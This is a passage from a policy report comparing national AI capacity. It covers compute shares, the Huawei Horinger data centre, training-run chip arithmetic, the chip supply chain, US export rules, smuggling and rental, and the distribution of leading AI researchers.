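| Capacity that national developers use | No full count | Unknown | At least 13%, if the lower estimate of cloud rental is right |

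The Chinese shares by ownership and use are calculations from the published estimates above. The American ownership figure covers only the five largest companies.

Much of the gap between 15 and 10 per cent may come from the number format used to measure chip speed. Most AI training has used 16-bit numbers, but many newer chips can also work with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise and take about half as long to process. Pilz and colleagues used 16-bit speed to calculate their shares of 75 and 15 per cent. On that measure, the American systems in their dataset perform 9.1 × 10^20 operations a second and the Chinese ones 1.9 × 10^20, a ratio of nearly five to one.

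Pilz and colleagues also convert the same machines into H100-equivalents, which widens the ratio to almost eight to one, with 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China. They divide each chip's speed at the shortest number length it supports, down to 8 bits, by the H100's speed at 8 bits. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so a chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic counts for half as much as it would in a 16-bit comparison. The figures imply that many of the Chinese systems used such chips. China's share of the combined capacity of the United States, China and the European Union is 16 per cent by 16-bit speed and 11 per cent in H100-equivalents.

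Both units are valid. A developer that trains with 16-bit numbers loses nothing if its chips lack an 8-bit mode, while one that has learned to train with 8-bit numbers gets much more out of newer hardware. Official targets are ambiguous in the same way. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a Chinese state network that aimed to provide more than 300 exaflops, or 3 × 10^20 operations a second, by 2025. That equals the output of 300,000 H100s if the target counts 16-bit operations, or 150,000 if it counts 8-bit operations.

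Counting chips without any conversion can mislead even more, as a comparison of two large data centres shows. For *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia and counted the cooling units on and around its buildings. The type and size of those units show how much heat they can remove, and so how much electricity the servers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI servers, 286 megawatts in total. Three were already running, judging by signs in the images such as moving cooling fans.

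Cottier and Bye then used the opening dates and Huawei's sales to estimate that Horinger holds 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 have about 2.5 times. They put Horinger's total at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre. But it has a fifth as many chips, if Woodward and Rogoyski's count of 550,000 at Colossus 2 is right, so comparing chip numbers would overstate Horinger's relative capacity nearly threefold.

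Horinger is probably among the largest sites in China. Cottier and Bye looked for others across the country's main data-centre regions and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that a fourth building will bring the site to 104,000 H100-equivalents by late December 2026 and a fifth will bring it to 141,000 in early 2028. The 2028 total would be an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

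### How many chips one training run needs

National totals mean more once the reader knows what a single run requires. The number of chips is

N = C / (p × u × t)

where C is the total number of operations in the run, p is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, u is utilisation (the fraction of that peak the run actually achieves) and t is the length of the run in seconds.

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, would need about 145,000 H100 chips to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits. At 40 per cent utilisation, which Pilz and colleagues assume when they make this calculation for past models, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in the 100 days. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the one that produced GPT-4 in 2023, would need about 5,800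 chips.

Changing any term in the formula changes the number of chips needed. At 30 per cent utilisation, the larger run needs 193,000 chips. With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, it might need as few as 72,000. A developer with half the chips can train for twice as long, but its model will be more dated when it is finished. The formula also assumes that the chips are close together, with fast connections and enough memory, which their rated speed does not guarantee.

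Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is Britain's largest public AI supercomputer. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with about the same rated speed as an H100. The next table shows how long each run would take on Isambard-AI, Horinger or Colossus 2 if the machine did nothing else and ran at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Site | H100-equivalents | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | about 5,400 | 106 days | 7.3 years |
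| Huawei Horinger, China | 81,000 | 7 days | 179 days |
| Colossus 2, United States | about 1.1 million | half a day | 13 days |

Isambard-AI could therefore train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in three and a half months, if Britain's researchers used it for nothing else. It is too small to train one on the scale of Grok 4. Isambard-AI easily exceeded Pilz and colleagues' threshold of 1 per cent of the leading system, which was about 2,000 H100s in March 2025. A machine of the same size that opened today would fall well short, because 1 per cent of Colossus 2, now the leading system, is about 11,000 H100s.

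Horinger, with 7 per cent of the leading site's capacity, could still finish a run as large as Grok 4's in six months, although uncertainty about its chips means the run could take from about 100 to 400 days. It could reach California's threshold of 10^26 in five or six weeks. China can therefore carry out one very large run despite its shortage of computing power, but the shortage limits how many such runs Chinese developers can carry out and how much else they can do at the same time.

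### Why a national total can mislead

No developer can use a country's whole stock. The five American companies hold 71 per cent of the world's capacity, an average of 14 per cent each, so a typical one of them owns more computing power than all of China. They compete with one another and rent capacity to rival laboratories. American developers as a group can do far more than Chinese ones, but any one American laboratory's lead over the best-equipped Chinese one is smaller than the national ratio.

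Fragmentation matters even more for regions with less computing power. Pilz and colleagues recorded 50,000 H100-equivalents in the European Union in March 2025 and think that true national totals were five to ten times what they found. By that estimate, the EU had between 250,000 and 500,000, enough in number for the training run that needs 145,000. But the chips belonged to many owners in many countries, and no European developer could have used most of them together.

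Many chips are also used to answer users' questions. In November 2026, according to Lim, Chinese media reported that DeepSeek had started cutting off free users' long conversations to save scarce computing power. A company in that position can do more training only if it reduces its service to users, which would lose it some customers or revenue. A government could order that switch in an emergency, so the chips that serve users still count towards what a state could do in one.

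Experiments take a large share of what remains. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. The spare capacity allows for trial runs and for work on several models at once. If a developer makes one final run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, and that run is a tenth of its research computation (about the share that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's final runs), it needs about 400,000 H100s working all year. The final run alone would need 145,000 for 100 days. A state with just enough chips for the final run therefore has little more than a third of what it needs for research, and it would need more chips to serve users.

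China might try to make up for having less computing power by concentrating it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one and considers the objection that China could pool its chips while the United States could not. The objection has some force, because China had two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly twice what Colossus 2, the largest site in the world, has now. A national project with half of China's chips would have roughly matched that site. The network that CSIS describes, which is meant to share computing power around the country, shows that Beijing has been thinking about pooling since at least 2022.

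But computing power is harder to combine over long distances than electricity. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, and they spend more time waiting when they are far apart. Pilz and colleagues still expect companies to spread single runs over several sites, because the largest runs will need more power than one site can supply, so distance makes training less efficient but not impossible. China's stock also mixes several generations of Nvidia and Huawei chips, which run different software at different speeds. Experiments are much easier to spread out, because each one can run separately on a few hundred or a few thousand chips. A pooled programme could use its best site for the final run and its other sites for the trial runs, which take most of the computation.

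## Access to advanced chips

A stock of chips loses its relative value quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, roughly as many as the world had at the end of 2025. A state that bought no new chips would see its share of the world's computing power fall by more than half within the year, even if every chip it already owned kept working. Its developers could repeat old training runs but could not match their competitors' next ones. A state's ability to develop frontier AI a year from now therefore depends on its access to new chips, and so on who makes them and who allows the state to buy them.

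### From design to finished chip

The leading designers of AI chips are American. Nvidia's chips supply as much as two-thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). AMD, Google and Amazon also design important AI chips. All four companies send their designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which prints them onto silicon wafers.

TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to project the pattern onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment, including the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals.

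The printed piece of silicon, called the logic die, does the arithmetic, but it sits idle unless the memory beside it can deliver data fast enough. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of it, and Micron in the United States is the third supplier. In the last step, advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring.

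The scarcest component has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates the share of each component's world supply that the four American designers use. In late 2024 they used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded, and memory became the bottleneck. By the second half of 2025 the four were using almost all the HBM in the world, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to last through 2027. Logic was easier to get, because AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the most advanced wafers and their designers could outbid phone makers for more. A government that wanted to start making AI chips now would still have to wait for memory, even if it had plenty of money and US approval.

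### What one link in the chain is worth

Controlling a step in chip production that few others can perform gives a firm, and potentially its government, a strong bargaining position. SK Hynix's customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines, including the ASML machines. Taiwan or the Netherlands could hold up almost any other country's AI programme by stopping exports. Disruption would hurt some countries more than others. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the American one.

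It is much easier to stop another state's AI programme than to build a frontier model. Taiwan makes logic dies to American designs, but these are useless for AI without memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines but has no factory that could produce an advanced AI chip. Liu and Turobov find that Japanese firms are present in many layers of the supply chain but hold few positions in each. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan have no developers near the frontier.

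South Korea comes closest to turning its place in the chip supply chain into an AI capability of its own. Samsung makes both logic chips and memory, and Korean teams already train large models, but the country's chip factories need Dutch machines. Having firms in every layer of the supply chain isn't enough either. Liu and Turobov record Chinese firms in most or all layers, yet China still cannot make the best logic chips or enough high-bandwidth memory.

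The United States also limits how these states can use their positions. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over many chips and components made abroad with American technology. In December 2024 Samsung shipped Chinese customers an estimated seven million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion. New American controls then effectively closed that market, even though Samsung is Korean.

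### American export rules as a map of states

The United States largely decides who may buy the best chips. Its export rules, issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), amount to an official classification of states.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a framework for "AI diffusion" that sorted the world into three tiers. The 18 allies in the top tier could import chips without a national cap: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier, which could import none, contained Macau and the states under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

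All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, Brazil and the Gulf states, were in the middle tier. A buyer there could import about 1,700 H100s a year under an exception, a figure converted from the limit that PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* gives in BIS's unit of chip performance. Larger orders counted towards a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, although approved data-centre operators could import more. The cap was about a third of the number needed for a 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's. It would have left a middle-tier state with enough chips to run AI services and train older kinds of model, but too few to compete at the frontier.

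In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the framework still showed other governments that the United States was willing and able to control their access to computing power.

No general system replaced it for the next 18 months. Washington instead made separate deals, including one to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. It also kept a rule from November 2023 that requires exporters to get a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, even if the company takes delivery in another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Washington did relax its policy on shipments to China itself. In January 2026 BIS began to judge licence applications for H200-class chips, a generation behind Nvidia's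 best, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions include adequate supply for American customers and testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie.

The rule that Washington announced on 16 November 2026 took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule formally abolishes most of the diffusion framework. It restores licence requirements for three groups of countries on BIS's lists, which together cover the arms-embargoed states, the Gulf and much of Central Asia. It also adds five countries where Washington thinks chips are especially likely to be diverted to China.

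| States | January 2025 framework (never enforced) | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| The 18 allies | No national cap | No licence for most buyers |
| India, Poland, Switzerland and many others | National cap | No licence for most buyers |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | National cap | Licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States |
| The Gulf states and much of Central Asia | National cap | Licence |
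| China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed states | No access | Licence, which now also covers large-scale rental abroad |

India, Poland and Switzerland do much better under the new rule than they would have under the old framework. Malaysia and Singapore do worse, but American cloud companies can keep building there if they file monthly reports. The rule therefore pushes data centres in South-East Asia towards American ownership, which leaves host countries with little control over the data centres on their territory.

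The rule on remote access depends on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of where the data centre is. A supplier needs a licence for chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed state. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. A training run on the scale of GPT-4 would take about two years on that many chips, and one on the scale of Grok 4 would take more than fifty.

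The threshold is less of an obstacle to trial runs, because a Chinese company could in principle rent just under the limit at each of many unconnected sites. Another gap, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Enforcement will depend partly on the host governments. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that penalties for a country that tolerates evasion could include import restrictions and new licence rules. Before any such penalties were imposed, according to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold.

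### What Huawei can make

China is the best available test of whether a state can stay near the frontier when others try to deny it chips. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips that are each about seven times as powerful on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's output at just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, the share would reach only 6 per cent.

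Because memory limits Huawei's production, Epoch AI built its estimate by counting the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Source of memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled before the 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The total matches what Huawei itself expects to sell, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. CFR, the American think tank, also estimates Huawei's output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026, although it assumes that Huawei will make two million chips. It estimates that the share will fall to 2 per cent in 2027.

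Even China's "domestic" chips depend on foreign parts. About a third of the 2026 chips use foreign memory from a stockpile that will probably run out this year. Huawei's leading Ascend chip last year also contained logic dies from TSMC. Huawei now relies more on SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

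The 880,000 H100-equivalents are about twice what one developer would need for a year's research programme built around a training run the size of Grok 4's. But much of this compute is unsuitable for training. Huawei designed the 750,000 chips with slower memory mainly for processing prompts, the first stage of answering a user's question. Its software is also much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

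Huawei's prospects improve towards the end of the decade. In an optimistic case from Epoch AI, China's production of HBM wafers grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, and Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be at most 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but more than half of what Nvidia is making now. China could probably reach today's frontier by 2030 without any foreign chips, though it would be well behind the frontier of that time.

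### Smuggled chips

Chinese companies also get Nvidia's chips illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that left the legal supply chain and the other on chips for sale in China.

Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowers that figure because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggled chips are detected. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

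Epoch AI estimates sales in the Chinese market, where selling these chips is legal, by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports, which gives a median of 700,000 chips.

The closeness of the two medians is only modest support for the estimate, because some of the same cases appear in both calculations and both rest on very wide guesses. The first also depends heavily on one company, Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm with close Chinese ties that accounts for about 111,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, recounts that Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed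 had imported. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model already allows for the possibility that none of these chips reached China.

Newer evidence suggests that large-scale smuggling has continued. Nanos and colleagues calculate that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Woodward and Rogoyski allow 130 to 180 megawatts for 100,000 chips. At that rate, the total is roughly 800,000 to 1.2 million chips, many of them more powerful than an H100.

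Trade statistics provide some evidence that AI chips reach China through third countries. China records importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records exporting to China. China registers where goods were made and Taiwan registers where it shipped them, so the gap shows that many servers pass through third countries. That isn't illegal in itself, and many ordinary servers take the same route. But servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests that they contain AI chips.

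### Rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could get Nvidia's best chips more easily by renting them abroad. This was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in South-East Asia to Alibaba. Companies could work around the distance. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and planned to take the finished models home.

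The US government took a closer interest in Chinese firms' overseas chip rentals after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In August 2026, an American agency was mapping how these firms rented the chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia tightened its own terms before the new rule arrived. It had begun to require its cloud partners abroad to keep at least 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

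### Do the controls work?

Prices are the best evidence that the controls make chips scarce in China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips sell for perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and Downing reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million on the black market by November 2026. Buyers would not pay this premium if Huawei's chips were a good substitute or if legal supply were adequate. Chinese executives have also complained openly. Egan quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on chip shipments.

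Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier only because of their talent, loopholes in the controls and distillation. It says American developers might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if the United States closed the loopholes and stopped the distillation. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from the policies it recommends, which is a reason for some caution about its forecast. The claim about loopholes has independent support, however. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

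That estimate also makes China's record weaker evidence of what a state could do if the controls didn't leak. Chinese developers came to within about three months of the frontier with a great deal of American hardware, which proves that the controls did leak.

Another argument against the controls is that they speed up the growth of a Chinese chip industry that they will eventually fail to constrain. Huawei's sales fit this account. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that the company expected AI chip revenue of $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Every company that has to use Ascend chips also helps Huawei find and fix faults in its software.

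The controls are only part of the explanation, since Beijing was investing heavily in semiconductors years before they began. Beijing has also limited imports itself. The United States approved H200 sales to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, according to Forkast, but the deals stalled while the buyers waited for Beijing's clearance. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences. Beijing seems willing to accept a worse shortage now to guarantee Huawei a market.

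The controls have clearly reduced the number of chips that Chinese developers can use and raised the price. It is still uncertain whether they can widen China's lag. The November rule is the first serious attempt to stop Chinese developers from renting chips, and the lag over the next year or two will be better evidence than anything so far. Smaller states would probably cope much worse with being denied chips than China has, because few could support a chip industry like Huawei's or attract smugglers on the same scale.

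### Capability on a revocable licence

The United Arab Emirates is in nearly the opposite position to China. It has permission to buy advanced chips but cannot make them. If the 500,000 chips a year in its agreement were B300s, they would equal about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's output for 2026. The chips from one year's delivery could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 12 days.

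The UAE's supply of advanced chips depends on American policy, which has changed repeatedly. Within two years the UAE has faced a proposed cap, received a generous bilateral deal and returned to a formal licence requirement. Washington also has a reason to supply less if the UAE nears the frontier, which is when the UAE would need the chips most. Egan, who supports partnership with the Gulf states, recommends that the United States keep frontier training at home and among its closest allies, supply other partners with computing power below that level, and use safeguards to stop the Gulf from overtaking it.

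The United States relies on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its best chips and is still considered capable of developing frontier AI. But those countries also depend on the United States for chip designs, customers and military protection, so each side would suffer badly from a break. The UAE offers money, land and energy, which American companies could find elsewhere, at a higher price or after a delay.

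Revoking a licence stops future deliveries but does not remove chips already installed. If American companies own and operate the machines, they could shut out local users, and the UAE would have to seize the data centres to keep using them. If an Emirati company owns and runs them, it could keep training for years, but its relative position would decline quickly. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, a fixed stock of chips would fall to less than a third of its former share after one year and to about 9 per cent of it after two.

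The UAE is not a frontier holder, because it cannot keep up with the frontier if the US government objects. The same is true, less obviously, of friendlier countries that buy all their chips from American firms. The 2025 framework, for example, would have capped chip purchases by Poland, a NATO member. An agreement concerned with a fixed level of danger needs a different test, which counts in full the chips already installed under a state's own control, even if the state can never buy more.

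## Leading researchers and engineers

Installed chips are of little use without people who know how to train a model on them. No government publishes a count of those people, so analysts count conference authors, citations or graduates instead. China leads on some of these measures and the United States on others.

### Who has frontier experience

About 220,000 leading AI authors and inventors worked in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. Very few of them have trained a frontier model. The Economist analysed 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, some of whom worked in marketing, design or management. DeepSeek's seven main papers have 356 authors between them, according to the Hoover Institution (2026). If about ten developers near the frontier each employ a few hundred people who have trained frontier models, there are a few thousand such people in the world.

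Leading researchers and engineers do several jobs. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* distinguishes research scientists, who think of new methods, from research engineers, who build the software for testing those methods quickly. Data-centre engineers keep huge clusters running, recover from hardware failures and write the low-level code that lets thousands of chips work in parallel. Good universities can train research scientists, but engineers can learn to run a cluster of 50,000 chips only where one exists.

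Published papers contain little of what leading researchers and engineers know. By Stanford HAI's count, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. Abecassis and colleagues note that leading laboratories rely on trade secrets instead of patents. Failed experiments use a lot of computing power and are rarely published, but the staff who ran them remember which ideas worked on a small model and failed on a large one.

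Leading researchers also learn which results to ignore. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared human experts and AI models on the same research problems. The best humans first measured how much the score varied when they repeated a run, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated one. These humans later discarded any improvement smaller than that variation.

### Conference authors

MacroPolo, a think tank that has since closed, built the best-known talent measure. It took a sample of authors at NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, and recorded where they had studied and where they worked. The country of a researcher's first degree stood in for country of origin. The Economist repeated the exercise with 600 papers from the December 2025 conference. The earlier figures below are MacroPolo's, as reported by Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in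 the United States?*

| NeurIPS authors | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First degree, 2019 | 29% | 20% |
| First degree, 2025 | about 50% | 12% |
| Workplace, 2019 | 11% | 59% |
| Workplace, 2022 | 28% | 42% |
| Workplace, 2025 | 37% | 32% |

In 2019, more leading researchers already came from China than from the United States, but more than five times as many worked in the United States as in China. American institutions still depend on people who studied elsewhere. In 2025, about 35 per cent of their authors had a Chinese first degree, the same share as had an American one.

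In The Economist's count by workplace, every other country has a far smaller share of the authors. South Korea, Britain and Germany each have about 4 per cent, and Singapore, Canada and Switzerland each have between 2 and 3 per cent.

A researcher can count toward different countries depending on whether the measure is origin, training or workplace. Yang Zhilin earned an undergraduate degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, then returned to China and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Yang is Chinese by origin and workplace but American by research training. Workplace matters most for estimating what a state could build next year, while origin is more useful for judging whom a government might persuade to return.

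The conference counts probably overstate China's strength. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion and that Chinese companies publish more openly, while many of the best American researchers work in secretive laboratories. The 2022 edition, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, found that far more of the top 2 per cent of researchers work in the United States than in any other country. That group is closer in size to the one that matters here.

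The counting rule also affects the result. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) describes a widely shared chart that gave an institution full credit for every paper listing at least one of its researchers as an author, which favors big collaborations. The chart's compiler also made a separate ranking by first author.

### Citations, population and migration

Lists of the most-cited researchers differ widely. One list, reported by the Chinese site NetEase, puts only 20 of the world's top 100 in the United States. Citations also take years to build up and depend on work being public, so they favour professors with long careers over engineers at closed laboratories.

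Citations can arrive late, as they did for DeepSeek's staff. The median author of its papers had 249 citations in 2025 and 681 a year later, partly because other researchers had been citing DeepSeek's work. A government looking for talent by citation count would have missed most of these people before they became famous.

Figures per head favour small, rich countries, but a laboratory needs a certain number of people whatever the size of the country's population. Stanford HAI ranks Switzerland first, with 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, just ahead of Singapore. The United States has 65 and Britain 50. In total, however, Germany has almost five times as many AI authors and inventors as Switzerland.

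Even the totals are a poor guide to which countries can train large models. South Korea has several teams that have trained large models from scratch, yet it has only 5,960 of these authors and inventors, compared with Brazil's 11,100. The dataset behind these figures also omits China.

In the same dataset, net migration into the United States fell from a peak of about 325 people in 2022 to 26 in 2025, both as 12-month averages. This is bad for American laboratories in the long run but changes little in the short run. Even if these are averages of monthly flows, the 2025 inflow adds less than 0.2 per cent a year to the people already there.

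Where they exist, staff lists come closest to identifying the leading researchers and engineers. They again show how much American developers rely on immigrants. Half the names on a leaked 2025 list of Meta's new "superintelligence" team were described as coming from China, and 15 per cent of the GPT-5 contributors had at least one Chinese degree. But most laboratories publish no such list, and authorship doesn't show who made the decisions.

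### The 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers

Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized economies could staff a joint frontier project by calling researchers home. Their main evidence is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China.

The list is the 100 most-cited people on Google Scholar whose profiles carried the tag "machine learning" in October 2025. The 87 are those who come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. A researcher born in France who has spent 20 years in California counts, and so does an American professor in Toronto. The other 13 come from one of the two countries and work in one of them. The *Blueprint* doesn't say how many of the 87 already live outside the United States and China, which is the number a recruiter would want first.

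The same test gives a much lower figure for the 2025 NeurIPS authors, about 41 per cent, assuming that nearly everyone working in China also comes from China. About 31 per cent worked outside the two countries. Another 32 per cent worked in the United States, and roughly three in ten of those had a first degree from a third country, which adds about 10 points. The gap between 41 and 87 per cent is probably due to age, since the most-cited researchers made their names when China produced far fewer leading researchers.

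A researcher's country of birth is also weak evidence that they would move back. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, after six years of visa trouble and political suspicion, 87 were still at American institutions. Ten had moved to China and three to other countries.

A joint project that wanted 350 experienced people, about as many as have signed DeepSeek's papers, would need a pool of about 2,700 expatriates in the United States if 13 per cent of them left within six years and every leaver joined the project. A government can improve on that rate. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025. Researchers who had returned told The Economist about a strong job market, interesting work and family.

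### What they cost

Leading researchers and engineers are paid very well, but their pay is small compared with the cost of chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation mentions alleged bonuses of up to $100 million for the most sought-after people in the United States. In China, government-sponsored packages include signing bonuses of more than $400,000, plus housing.

Hoover found that 31 people had worked on all seven DeepSeek papers. Paying 31 people $100 million each would cost $3.1 billion, which is about the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for one cluster of 100,000 chips. A state that can afford to build frontier models can therefore afford such a team, at least in principle.

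A government without a large computing cluster may be unable to offer researchers the work they could do at American laboratories. Access to the best computing resources is one of the main reasons researchers choose those laboratories. A state that is short of either chips or talent will therefore find it harder to obtain the other.

### DeepSeek and Meta

DeepSeek is the best evidence that a country can produce such a team mostly by itself. Hoover could trace the careers of 271 of DeepSeek's 356 authors, and 145 of those 271 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek-R1 held a foreign degree.

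The leading group is more international than that suggests. Only ten of the 31 people on every paper belong to the purely Chinese group, so up to 21 may have spent time at an institution abroad, perhaps without taking a degree there. The 80 authors with some American affiliation are the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. The exact proportions are uncertain because Zegart and Johnston's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek* uses data from OpenAlex, a public database that can confuse authors who share a name.

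I would be a mistake to conclude that any country could do the same, because China supplies half of the world's NeurIPS authors.

But a shortage of researchers is probably not what stops the next countries down. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers in 2025, so 4 per cent of its authors is roughly a thousand people. South Korea, Britain and Germany each have enough researchers to fill a laboratory the size of DeepSeek. Their main shortage is of people who have already managed very large training runs.

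Meta is an example of the opposite case, a developer with plenty of chips and too few of the right people. It is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity, yet Abecassis and colleagues still cited it as a laggard in November 2025. Meta had already begun to rebuild by then, having staffed its superintelligence laboratory in June 2025. That team released its first model in April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. By September the company said it had caught up with its rivals (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*).

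Meta released a new family of models on 12 October. In *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) placed the company at the frontier. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model at the time by a clear margin.

Meta reached the frontier about 16 months after hiring a new team. This fits the view that a shortage of skilled people had been holding it back, though Meta was also buying more chips and had reorganised its research, and nobody can separate the effects. Few states could do the same, because Meta already had the computing power and could hire from rivals in the same country without asking anyone to emigrate.

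### AI that does research work

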